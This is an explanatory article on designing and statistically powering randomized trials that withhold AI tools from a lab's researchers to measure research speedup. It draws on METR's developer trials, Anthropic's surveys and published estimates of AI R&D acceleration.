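# Statistical power of trials that withhold AI from researchers in small, uneven research staffs

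## What a withholding trial is and what statistical power means

A withholding trial is an experiment in which an organization takes AI tools away from randomly chosen people, tasks or periods and compares the results with work done using AI. This measures how much faster or more productive AI makes the people who use it. Such a trial is a type of human uplift study, the term *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses for randomized trials and similar experiments that compare human performance with and without AI. Many uplift studies give AI to people who would otherwise lack it, whereas participants in a withholding trial already use AI every day.

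Statistical power is the probability that a trial finds a statistically significant effect when an effect of a stated size exists. It is important for AI labs because their research staffs number in the hundreds and individual researchers differ widely in output. A trial with low power can easily miss a real speedup, and a careless reader may then take the result as proof that AI doesn't speed up research.

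### How the trial works

Suppose the 300 researchers in a lab each log two tasks a week, or 600 in total. A task might be repairing a data pipeline, or running one experiment and writing it up. Before starting a task, the researcher writes down what it involves and how long it should take. A computer then randomly assigns the task, with equal odds, to be one where AI is allowed or one where it is not. At the end, the researcher records the hours spent.

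METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of this form on experienced open-source programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that a lab could copy almost unchanged. The ban covered all generative AI, including autocomplete based on a language model, but not ordinary search engines. When the coin flip allowed AI, people could use any tool or none, so the trial measured the effect of having AI available. Screen recordings let the researchers check compliance, meaning whether people used or avoided AI as assigned.

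Participants defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Because chance alone chose the condition, hard tasks and fast workers were spread roughly equally across the two conditions. Any remaining difference between them comes from AI or from luck.

A lab could flip the coin for each person, team or fortnight instead of each task. The unit of randomization is whatever the lab flips the coin for.

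### Why labs and evaluators want this evidence

Surveying researchers is much cheaper than running a trial. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 59% of their work and gaining 50% in productivity from it. But people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed afterwards that AI had cut their task times by 20%, when it had lengthened them by 19%. Anthropic replies that the conditions METR blamed for the slowdown, such as large codebases that the programmer already knows well, resemble the work its staff say they keep away from Claude. That may be right, but a survey with no comparison group cannot confirm it.

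Surveys have still influenced safety decisions. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on one, and METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the sample size, the coarse questions, their framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work. This is an improvement, but respondents still had to guess what their work would be like without AI.

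Usage and output figures have a different problem, which is that they don't show what the same people would have finished in the same period without AI. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Coding is only part of a researcher's job, as Kwa (2026) points out, and Becker and colleagues add that AI can produce wordier code, or lead people to split one change into several, with no more work getting done. Staff in the 2025 survey also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude, and a count of finished work includes all of it, however little the lab needed it.

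Outside evaluators also have reason to care, because AI companies' safety policies now include thresholds for how far AI accelerates research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The reviewers had unusual access, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted still had several plausible interpretations. Most outsiders see far less. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the public evidence as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A randomized trial would at least produce an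 estimate with a known margin of error.

### Whether any lab has published one

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have published a randomized trial that withholds AI from its own researchers during their ordinary work.

Several experiments come close to withholding AI from researchers. Anthropic has published a randomized trial with software developers, but it tested whether using AI interferes with learning new skills. A registry entry titled *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* describes a large technology firm that withheld AI tools from randomly chosen sales and support staff over several quarters of 2024 and 2025, which shows that a company can run such a trial on its own employees during normal business. The most recent is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster.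 All of them had AI, and they were randomly assigned either a newer or an older model.

A lab may have run such a trial and not published the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it: training metrics, benchmark scores, speedup analyses, forecasts and staff interviews. The list names no randomized trial, but "speedup analyses" could include one. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people running uplift studies, only one of whom worked at an AI company. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were unlikely ever to be made public, for proprietary or security reasons.

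Cost and timing probably explain part of the gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies compare human-only, AI-only and mixed teams on research tasks, but rates this as only moderately feasible because skilled participants are expensive. It suggests self-reports as a less demanding but less objective substitute. A METR post (2026) on lessons from a biology trial notes that in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release cycles.

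### Speedups as logarithms

A speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so 2× means twice as fast. When measured by output, the speedup is output with AI divided by output without it. Percentages can be confusing because cutting task time by 50% is a 2× speedup, while raising output by 50% is a 1.5× speedup.

Analysts work instead with the log speedup, written δ, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio. A speedup of 1.2× becomes 0.18, 1.5× becomes 0.41 and 2× becomes 0.69. No effect is zero, and working half as fast is −0.69, the same size as working twice as fast but with the opposite sign. Logs turn division into subtraction, so the estimate is the average log time without AI minus the average log time with it. They also give equal weight to equal proportional savings on short and long tasks. Saving 10 minutes on a 20-minute task and saving 10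 hours on a 20-hour task are both 2× speedups, but in raw hours the long task would far outweigh the short one.

The example lab's numbers are on this scale. "Spread" in the table means standard deviation, the usual measure of how far values lie from their average.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 300 | Example |
| Tasks per researcher per week | 2 | Example |
| Residual spread of log task time (σ) | 0.62 | Inferred from METR's 2025 trial |
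| Spread of log output between people | 0.8 | Assumption |
| Spread of log output within a person, between periods | 0.6 | Assumption |
| Spread of log speedup between people | 0.4 | Assumption |
| Statistical test | Two-sided at 5%, 80% power | Assumption |

The residual spread is the variation left after the analyst accounts for known differences between tasks, such as the forecast of how long each would take. The value of 0.62 follows from the number of tasks in METR's 2025 trial and the width of the interval that METR (2026) reports for it, a slowdown of 2% to 39%. At that value, a task one standard deviation slower than expected takes about 1.9 times as long as expected.

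### Standard error, confidence interval and false positive

Suppose the lab runs its trial on 100 tasks, 50 with AI and 50 without. Had the coins fallen differently, or had other tasks come up that month, the estimate would have come out somewhat higher or lower. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value that is due to chance. With N tasks split evenly, the average log time in each half has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of σ² ÷ (N/2). Subtracting one average from the other adds the two variances, which gives 4σ²/N, and the standard error is the square root:

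SE = 2σ / √N

For 100 tasks that is 2 × 0.62 / 10, or 0.124.

Chance errors of this sort roughly follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. The 95% confidence interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many trials, 95% of such intervals contain the true value. If the 100 tasks yield an estimate of 1.2×, the interval on the log scale runs from −0.06 to 0.43, or from 0.94× to 1.53×. The lab could not rule out that AI slows people down slightly or that it makes them one and a half times as fast.

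Analysts call a result statistically significant at the 5% level when this interval excludes zero, which happens when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The test is two-sided because either a slowdown or a speedup would count as an effect. If AI made no difference, 5% of trials would still produce a significant result by chance, called a false positive.

### Power and the 2.8 rule

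The opposite mistake is to miss an effect that exists. Suppose the true log speedup is δ. Estimates from repeated trials would then scatter around δ in a bell curve, and the lab wants 80% of them to land above the significance line at 1.96 standard errors. In any bell curve, 80% of the values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the center. The center therefore has to sit 0.84 standard errors above the line:

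δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the design would detect with 80% power. It is larger than 1.96 standard errors, because a true effect of exactly that size produces a significant result only half the time.

With 100 tasks, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.124 = 0.35, or a speedup of about 1.4×. To detect a smaller effect, the lab needs more tasks. Because of the square root in the formula, halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many.

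| Tasks in the trial | Standard error | Minimum detectable log speedup | As a speedup | Power if the true speedup is 1.2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.124 | 0.35 | 1.42× | 31% |
| 400 | 0.062 | 0.17 | 1.19× | 84% |
| 1,600 | 0.031 | 0.09 | 1.09× | Over 99% |

Each row halves the detectable log speedup of the row above, and each takes four times the data.

### Why a research lab is a hard case

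The example lab does four hundred tasks in less than a week, so a trial of that size would be easy if the table's assumptions held. But the table relies on three assumptions that aren't safe in a research lab: that AI helps everyone equally, that all participants follow the rules, and that hours per task are what the lab cares about.

The lab has only 300 people and cannot recruit more for an experiment. That is a respectable number for the field, since the median study in the sample of Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants, but in practice many of the 300 will be unavailable or unwilling. Extra tasks are a poor substitute for extra people. If the same 20 volunteers did a thousand more tasks, the lab could estimate the speedup for those 20 precisely but would know little more about the other 280.

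Those people also differ greatly in output. With a spread of 0.8 in log output, a researcher one standard deviation above the middle of the staff produces about 2.2 times as much as one in the middle, a gap larger than most of the speedups the trial is meant to detect. If chance puts more of the prolific people on one side, the comparison shifts for reasons unrelated to AI. The benefit of AI varies too. Under the assumed spread of 0.4, if the typical speedup is 1.5×, a researcher one standard deviation above that gets about 2.2×, and a researcher one standard deviation below gets almost no speedup.

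Power also depends on which outcome the trial counts. The lab logs some 31,000 tasks a year, but perhaps only a handful of results that change how it trains its models, and those are what its leadership most wants AI to speed up. Rare outcomes provide very little statistical information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial with 153 participants, half as many as the example lab has researchers. Its main outcome was whether a novice completed an entire laboratory workflow. In the group with AI, 5.2% did so, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, or about four people against five. The difference was far from statistically significant. But even if AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of that size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting the effect.

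## Deciding how large a speedup the trial must detect

The designer has to choose how large a speedup the trial should detect before setting the number of tasks, because that number depends on it. Published estimates of how much AI speeds up work at frontier labs vary too widely to give an immediate answer. They range from 1.1× to about 12×, partly because people are measuring different things.

### Tasks, researchers and the lab

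A task speedup compares the hours that one task takes with and without AI. A researcher speedup compares how much a person gets done in a month, part of which goes to reading, meetings and waiting that AI may hardly shorten. The speedup of the lab's overall progress compares how fast its models improve, which depends on computing power for experiments and training runs as well as on people.

Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding, and AI makes coding 4× as fast but does nothing for the other half. The same work now takes an eighth of a week of coding plus half a week of everything else, or 0.625 weeks. The 4× speedup on coding therefore makes the researcher only 1.6× as fast overall. If the faster researchers then have to wait for the same number of chips, the lab's speedup is less than 1.6×.

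Randomizing AI access by task measures the task speedup. Randomizing it by person or by whole week can measure the researcher speedup, provided the lab has a sound way to score a person's output. Neither design can measure the speedup in the lab's overall progress, because everyone in the lab shares one cluster, one codebase and one set of colleagues. When AI helps somebody build a tool that the whole lab uses, the people without AI get faster too, and the comparison misses that gain. The trial can also overstate the benefit, since researchers with AI may run more experiments by taking chips that the others would have used, which adds nothing to the lab's total. Measuring overall progress by experiment would require randomizing AI access across many labs.

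### From lines of code to the pace of research

A calculation that Kwa published in July 2026 shows how much a large number can shrink on the way from code to research. It starts from Anthropic's figure of 8× as much merged code per day. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. He then applies a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

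output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Each exponent is the share of time that its activity took before AI. If the amount of code rises 8× and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The estimated overall gain depends little on how easily code can substitute for other work, which the formula fixes. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking to match, researchers would move time away from coding, and AI would have to make each hour of coding about 23× as productive for them to produce 8× the code. The freed time would bring their overall gain to 2.75×. If code substitutes well for other work, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding, an hourly gain of 4.8× would explain the 8×, and the overall gain would be 2.91×. The estimate falls somewhat further, to between 2.3× and 2.7×, if AI helps less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes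 code.

The last step is from researchers to research, which also needs compute for experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute stays fixed, a 2.83× researcher speedup makes research 1.77× as fast. Doubling research speed would take a researcher speedup of about 3.5×.

The exponents are guesses. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt calls labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible", which would put Kwa's 1.77× anywhere from 1.4× to 2.1×. Unlike Kwa, Greenblatt also accounts for larger training runs, which he credits with about a third of AI progress and which faster researchers do not affect. With that adjustment, the lab's overall progress speeds up by only about 1.5×.

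Kwa worries most about the 8× input. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers completed tasks both with and without access to AI, and they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they had access. If AI makes Anthropic's code wordier by a factor in the middle of that range, the 8× falls to 4.4× and the researcher speedup is about 2×. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. Some people may code more because it has become more fun.

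Kwa still thinks the researcher speedup at Anthropic is probably over 2×, with a central estimate of about 2.5×. His colleague Nate Rush finds 2× plausible but objects to relying so heavily on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5×. Kwa's basic formula would then give a researcher speedup of only 1.6×.

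### Speed, value and bottlenecks

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026, shows a similar gap. The median respondent reported working 3× as fast, but the medians for the value of the work were between 1.4× and 2×, depending on the question. METR expected such a gap because AI changes which tasks people take on. One of its examples is an academic who spends four hours a week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Counting those four hours at 30× and the rest of the week at 1× gives an average speedup of 3.9×, even if the website has little value.

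The same mistake can occur in a withholding trial. If researchers list their tasks expecting to have AI, they will include work that is only worth doing because AI makes it quick, and the measured speedup will be large but not very informative. METR suspects that the tasks in its own trials fell somewhere between what people would choose with AI and what they would choose without it. The example lab should ask its researchers to list work that it would want done with or without AI.

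In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated producing 4× as much as with no AI, on projects they would have been working on regardless. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and Redwood Research offered a low-confidence guess of about 1.55× for the same model. By November the informal reports had grown to about 12×, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity.

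Data from ordinary software companies give some reason to doubt that gains of this size reach the final product. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at about 700 firms to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests (code changes submitted for review) by 23%. But the number of issues and projects that firms finished did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The extra code was held up in review, which took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

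Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a steeper drop among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, where AI raised saved code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Neither study is a randomized trial, and neither covers AI research. Still, Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company too. A trial that records only the author's hours would miss the extra reviewing, because it falls on colleagues in both conditions.

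In November 2026, METR instead assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×, and METR would not be surprised if the truth were near 1.3× or 3×. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4× when models from other labs are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

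A withholding trial could not check any of these figures directly, because they compare one period with another, and programmers already had some AI help in the earlier one. But people have used the overall pace of progress to estimate the speedup of individual researchers. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace takes a labor speedup of 4× to 9× at first, and perhaps 10× after some months, since each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Greenblatt's constants give about 5.3×.

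The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, is a doubling of overall capabilities progress compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. A trial that found a 2× researcher speedup would be evidence that the lab was still some way short of that threshold, which is set in terms of overall progress, not researcher speed.

### With AI, compared with what

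The designer also has to decide which AI models to withhold. Most of the researcher figures above compare current AI with no AI. A lab could instead withhold only its newest model and let people keep using the older ones, much as METR did in its eight-hour experiment. That is less disruptive, but the effect to detect is much smaller.

Kwa gives code output by quarter, which allows a rough comparison. Compared with the years before AI agents, output per person was 2.5× as high in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8× in the first quarter of 2026, when staff had Mythos Preview, and 8× in the second. Taking square roots, as Kwa's formula does, gives researcher speedups of 1.6×, 2.4× and 2.8×.

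Combining the previous section's formulas, δ = 2.8 × SE and SE = 2σ/√N, gives the number of tasks needed to detect a log speedup of δ:

N = (5.6σ/δ)²

which is about 12/δ² when σ is 0.62. The table applies this to Kwa's figures, treating each researcher speedup as if it were a task speedup of the same size.

| What people use | What the trial compares it with | Speedup | Log speedup | Tasks needed |
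|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI of mid-2026 | No AI | 2.8× | 1.04 | 11 |
| AI of early 2026 | No AI | 2.4× | 0.88 | 16 |
| AI of early 2026 | AI of late 2025 | 1.5× | 0.42 | 68 |
| AI of mid-2026 | AI of early 2026 | 1.17× | 0.16 | 470 |

Detecting the effect of removing one quarter's improvement takes about 40 times as many tasks as detecting the effect of removing AI entirely. These figures are only illustrative, because staff were also getting better at using the tools over those months. Wordiness is less of a problem in the lower two rows, because AI already wrote most of the code by late 2025.

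Which AI the trial withholds should depend on the decision it has to inform. If the threshold is defined relative to the pace of research before AI, the trial should withhold all AI, while a lab that wants to know what its latest model added should withhold only that model. But a researcher who loses all AI in 2026 does not go back to working as in 2023. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's article, had not written any code themselves for about five months. People like that are out of practice, and Claude has written most of their codebase. Withholding all AI would therefore measure what the lab would lose if AI disappeared tomorrow, which could well be more than it gained by adopting AI.

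### Detecting a speedup, passing a threshold and estimating the size

A trial should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change someone's decision. The size required depends on what the lab wants to know: whether AI helps at all, whether the speedup exceeds some threshold, or how big the speedup is.

A large speedup takes few tasks to detect. A true speedup of 2× has a log of 0.69, so the trial needs 12/0.69², or about 25 tasks. (The bell-curve approximation slightly understates the number needed in so small a trial, so 27 would be safer.) The example lab logs 600 tasks a week and could collect that many in a morning. But it would learn little about the size of the speedup. If the estimate were exactly 2×, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.2× to 3.3×, which includes both Redwood Research's guess of 1.55× and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5×.

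A trial shows that the speedup exceeds 2× only if the whole interval lies above 2×, so the number of tasks it needs depends on how far the true speedup is from 2×. If the true speedup is 2.5×, that distance is the log of 2.5/2, or 0.22, and the trial needs about 240 tasks. It would need the same number to show that a true speedup of 1.6× falls short of 2×, because 2/1.6 equals 2.5/2. In principle, a trial with 240 tasks could distinguish Kwa's central estimate from the 1.6× that follows from Rush's objections, as long as the lab would have wanted those tasks done anyway.

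The number of tasks a trial needs rises steeply as the true speedup approaches the threshold. Showing that a speedup is above 2× takes about 75 tasks if the true value is 3×, and about 1,300 if it is 2.2×. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97×. That indicator concerned the company's overall acceleration, which no task trial measures, but if 1.97× were a task speedup, showing that it was below 2× would take about 53,000 tasks, more than the example lab completes in a year and a half. A lab that expects its speedup to be near a threshold is better off reporting a range than trying to prove which side it is on.

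Estimating the size of the speedup requires the most tasks of these aims, unless the true speedup is close to a threshold. To estimate it within 10%, the lab needs a 95% interval that extends no more than the log of 1.1, or 0.095, on either side of the estimate. The standard error must then be 0.095/1.96, or 0.049, and solving 2σ/√N for N gives about 650 tasks. This number is the same whether AI makes people 1.2× or 5× as fast. Getting within 5% would take about 2,500 tasks.

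| Goal | Tasks needed | 95% interval if the estimate equals the true speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a true speedup of 2× | 25 | 1.2× to 3.3× |
| Show that a true 2.5× exceeds 2× | 240 | 2.1× to 2.9× |
| Estimate a true 2.5× to within 10% | 650 | 2.3× to 2.8× |

Even 650 tasks is little more than a week's work for the example lab, but these counts assume that AI helps everyone equally. If the speedup varies between researchers, precision suffers most. At the assumed spread of 0.4 in log speedup, the previous section's 20 volunteers would leave a margin of error of nearly 20% on the average speedup for the whole staff, however many tasks they did. They could still easily detect a 2× speedup. So if AI makes researchers two or three times as fast, an effect will be easy to detect, and most of the work of designing a trial will go into making the estimate precise.

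There is also a limit to how much precision is useful. Suppose the lab establishes that its researchers work 4× as fast, give or take 10%. Under the rule of thumb for labor and compute, that 10% changes the implied speed of research by about 5%. By comparison, raising the exponent on labor from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the implied speed from 1.5× to 2.6×.

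## Measuring task time when a few tasks take most of the hours

The number of tasks a trial needs rises with the square of the residual spread, so the example lab's value of 0.62 strongly affects how many tasks it needs. That value comes from METR's early-2025 trial, which is still the best public source on how much real technical tasks vary in length within a randomized trial.

### METR's early-2025 trial

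Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged over 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. Before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on a task, the programmers forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. They completed 246 real tasks from their projects, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported their own hours. The average task took two hours.

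The analysis was a regression on the log of task time:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast) + error

Here AI equals 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it did not, and the forecast is the one for working without AI. Including the forecast reduces noise because it predicts much of the variation in task length. The coefficient b, which is the log speedup with its sign reversed, was about 0.17, corresponding to the 19% slowdown.

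This result is out of date as a measure of AI. The programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, and METR's follow-up trial in late 2025 already suggested a speedup. The figures on how much task times vary are probably less out of date, since much of that variation comes from the tasks and the people.

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects that the regression gives every programmer the same speedup and treats the errors as independent. The errors could be dependent because the programmers chose the order of their tasks and could tire, or get better with the tool, as they went along. The common speedup is a smaller problem, because with random assignment b still estimates the average effect on log time when the effect differs from person to person.

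The order of tasks is a more serious worry. Someone who saves the tasks without AI for the mornings, when they have more energy, makes AI look worse than it is. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but could not rule it out. They found a similar slowdown after leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks each person did, which is evidence against a large learning effect. Standard errors that allow for similarity between one person's tasks were also close to the originals, although resampling programmers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval.

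### How the interval implies a spread of 0.62

On the log scale, the trial's 95% interval of 2% to 39% runs from 0.020 to 0.329, a width of 0.309. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.309/3.92, or 0.079. When the two conditions have different numbers of tasks, the standard error is σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), which gives:

0.079 = σ × √(1/136 + 1/110) = σ × 0.128

The residual spread σ is therefore 0.62, though it could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.63 because METR rounded the ends of the interval. The trial's minimum detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.079, or 0.22, so METR had 80% power only for effects that made tasks at least about 25% longer or 20% shorter.

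A research lab might well see a larger spread. METR asked for tasks of no more than two hours and told people to break up longer ones. One programmer described the result as the usual tasks "sampled from the small end". The example lab's researchers log two tasks a week, so the average task takes 20 hours if those tasks fill a 40-hour week.

### Lognormal times and noisy averages

Task times are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. We would expect this if causes of delay multiply, as when an unfamiliar codebase doubles a task's time and an unreliable cluster adds half as much again. If the median task takes 10 hours and σ is 0.62, 95% of tasks take between 3 and 34 hours. If σ is 1.5, 95% take between half an hour and about 190 hours.

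The long tasks pull the average above the median. From the formula for lognormal moments, which appears in *Performance Variability and Project Dynamics*, it follows that:

average = median × exp(σ²/2)

variance = average² × (exp(σ²) − 1)

The formula for the average can be used to estimate σ from other data. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) examines about 10,000 tasks from a software company with 22 developers. Tasks that the developers expected to take one hour took 1.36 hours on average, with a geometric mean, which equals the median for lognormal times, of 1.1 hours. Tasks they expected to take 100 hours took 63 hours on average, with a geometric mean of 38. If the times are lognormal, σ is about 0.65 for the one-hour tasks, close to METR's value, and 1.0 for the 100-hour tasks.

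The example lab's tasks fall between those two lengths, so a σ of 0.62 is probably somewhat low. If σ were 1.0, a trial would need 2.6 times as many tasks as the earlier tables give.

The lognormal is only an approximation. *Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities* (2017) compared five distributions on bug-fixing times and found that the stretched exponential fitted best. In a forum comment, Korenblit, a data science student, reported that the times of METR's human testers on benchmark tasks have more extreme values than a lognormal allows, even after taking logs. This matters little for an average of several hundred log times, which will follow a bell curve closely anyway, but it matters more for an average of raw hours because a few extreme tasks can dominate it.

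How much noisier are raw hours? With n tasks in a condition, the average log time has a variance of σ²/n. For raw hours, the relevant quantity is the variance of the average as a fraction of the average squared, which is (exp(σ²) − 1)/n. If AI speeds up all tasks equally, both comparisons estimate the same speedup, and the comparison of raw averages needs more tasks by a factor of:

(exp(σ²) − 1) / σ²

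| Spread (σ) | Share of hours in the longest 10% of tasks | Extra tasks needed with raw averages | Tasks to detect 1.2×, using logs | Tasks to detect 1.2×, using raw averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 25% | 1.2 times as many | 360 | 440 |
| 1.0 | 39% | 1.7 times as many | 940 | 1,600 |
| 1.5 | 59% | 3.8 times as many | 2,100 | 8,000 |

Analyzing the logarithms of task times instead of the raw times shortens the example lab's data collection by less than a day at METR's spread, but from 13 weeks to less than four at a spread of 1.5. The spread can be even larger if the analyst doesn't adjust for task difficulty. *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (2016) lists a spread of about 2 for task completion times, at which comparing raw averages would take 13 times as many tasks as comparing logs.

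In METR's trial, the simple averages implied that AI lengthened tasks by 34%, while the regression estimated 19%. Becker and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, which put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition. The average forecast of the time needed without AI was 116 minutes for those tasks and 106 minutes for the others. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, close to the regression's 1.19, so adjusting for the forecasts accounts for most of the gap and taking logs accounts for less.

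### What logs do to total hours

Taking logs of task times gives short and long tasks equal weight. This is harmless if AI speeds up every task by the same proportion, but misleading if AI helps more with short tasks and the lab wants to know how many hours AI saves.

Suppose the example lab's 600 tasks for a week would take 12,000 hours without AI, or 40 hours for each of its 300 researchers. 540 of the tasks are short and take 10 hours each on average, and the other 60 are long and take 110 hours each on average. AI makes the short tasks twice as fast and does not speed up the long ones.

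With AI, the short tasks take 2,700 hours instead of 5,400, and the long ones still take 6,600. The total falls from 12,000 hours to 9,300, a speedup of 1.29×. But the average log speedup is 0.62, or 1.87×, because the short tasks make up nine tenths of all tasks and have a log speedup of 0.69, while the long ones have zero. If AI instead doubled the speed of only the long tasks, the average log speedup would be equivalent to 1.07×, and the speedup in total hours would be 1.38×.

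Neither number is a mistake. The log estimate describes the average proportional saving per task, and the ratio of total hours describes how much faster the lab gets through its whole workload. A lab that quotes 1.87× as the amount by which AI stretches its staff's time has answered the wrong question, and it may not notice, because the interval around the wrong answer is narrow:

| Method | Speedup | 95% interval with 600 tasks |
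|---|---|---|
| Average of logs, adjusted for task type | 1.87× | 1.69× to 2.06× |
| Separate log estimates for short and long tasks, combined by hours | 1.29× | 1.03× to 1.62× |
| Ratio of raw average hours | 1.29× | 0.90× to 1.85× |

The method in the middle row is a form of weighting. The analyst groups tasks by forecast length, estimates a speedup for each group using logs, and applies each speedup to that group's share of the hours. The interval is wide because only 60 of the 600 tasks are long, and those 60 account for most of the hours. Over five weeks, the lab could narrow it by entering all 300 of its long tasks but only 300 of its 2,700 short ones. The trial would still have 600 tasks, and the interval would shrink to between 1.16× and 1.44×.

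Poisson regression estimates the effect on average hours directly. Although designed for counts, it also works for hours if the standard errors do not rely on the Poisson distribution's assumption about variance. It models the log of the average time, whereas METR's regression models the average of the log times. With no other information about the tasks, it gives the ratio of raw averages in the bottom row. Adding the forecasts makes the interval in this example about as narrow as the one in the middle row. Poisson regression takes less work than grouping tasks and needs no cutoff between short and long, but a handful of very long tasks can still change the estimate substantially.

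Trimming removes this noise by dropping the longest tasks, which cause it. If the lab drops tasks it forecast to be long, the comparison remains fair, but the 2× result applies only to the short tasks and leaves out more than half of the hours. Dropping tasks that turned out to be long is worse, because AI affects which tasks those are.

Estimators built for heavy tails reduce the influence of extreme values without discarding them. A lab can compare medians, for example, or fit a regression whose errors follow a Student-t distribution, which allows for more outliers than a bell curve does. These methods suit a lab that wants to know the speedup on a typical task and has some extreme values in its logs. They do not estimate total hours, because they give the longest tasks less weight.

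One could instead fit a lognormal curve to each condition and calculate the average hours from it. The result depends on getting the tail right, and AI may change the spread as well as the median. One of METR's programmers spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the code. If AI halves the median time but such episodes are common enough to raise σ from 0.62 to 1.0, average hours fall by a factor of only 1.47. Becker and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that the errors have the same distribution with and without AI. A lab can check that assumption by comparing the spread of the residuals in the two conditions.

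The example lab could sensibly report both the log estimate, which has the most power to detect an effect of AI, and an estimate of total hours that uses the forecasts. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the speedup depends on task length, and the estimates for short and long tasks are more useful than any single number.

### Tasks that take weeks

Some research tasks will still be open when the trial ends. In Jones and Cullum's data, 1,848 of 10,266 tasks were still listed as under development when the company took its snapshot, although some may have been finished without anyone updating their status. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) covers 61,817 tasks from 45 software projects. In the project with the most tasks, the number of tasks lasting a given number of working days fell as a power law, with exponents of −1 and −1.6 on either side of a bend at about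 nine days. If a power law this shallow continued indefinitely, it would have no finite average, because ever longer tasks would keep pushing the average up. These durations are elapsed working days, not hours of work, but elapsed time determines how many tasks a four-week trial leaves unfinished.

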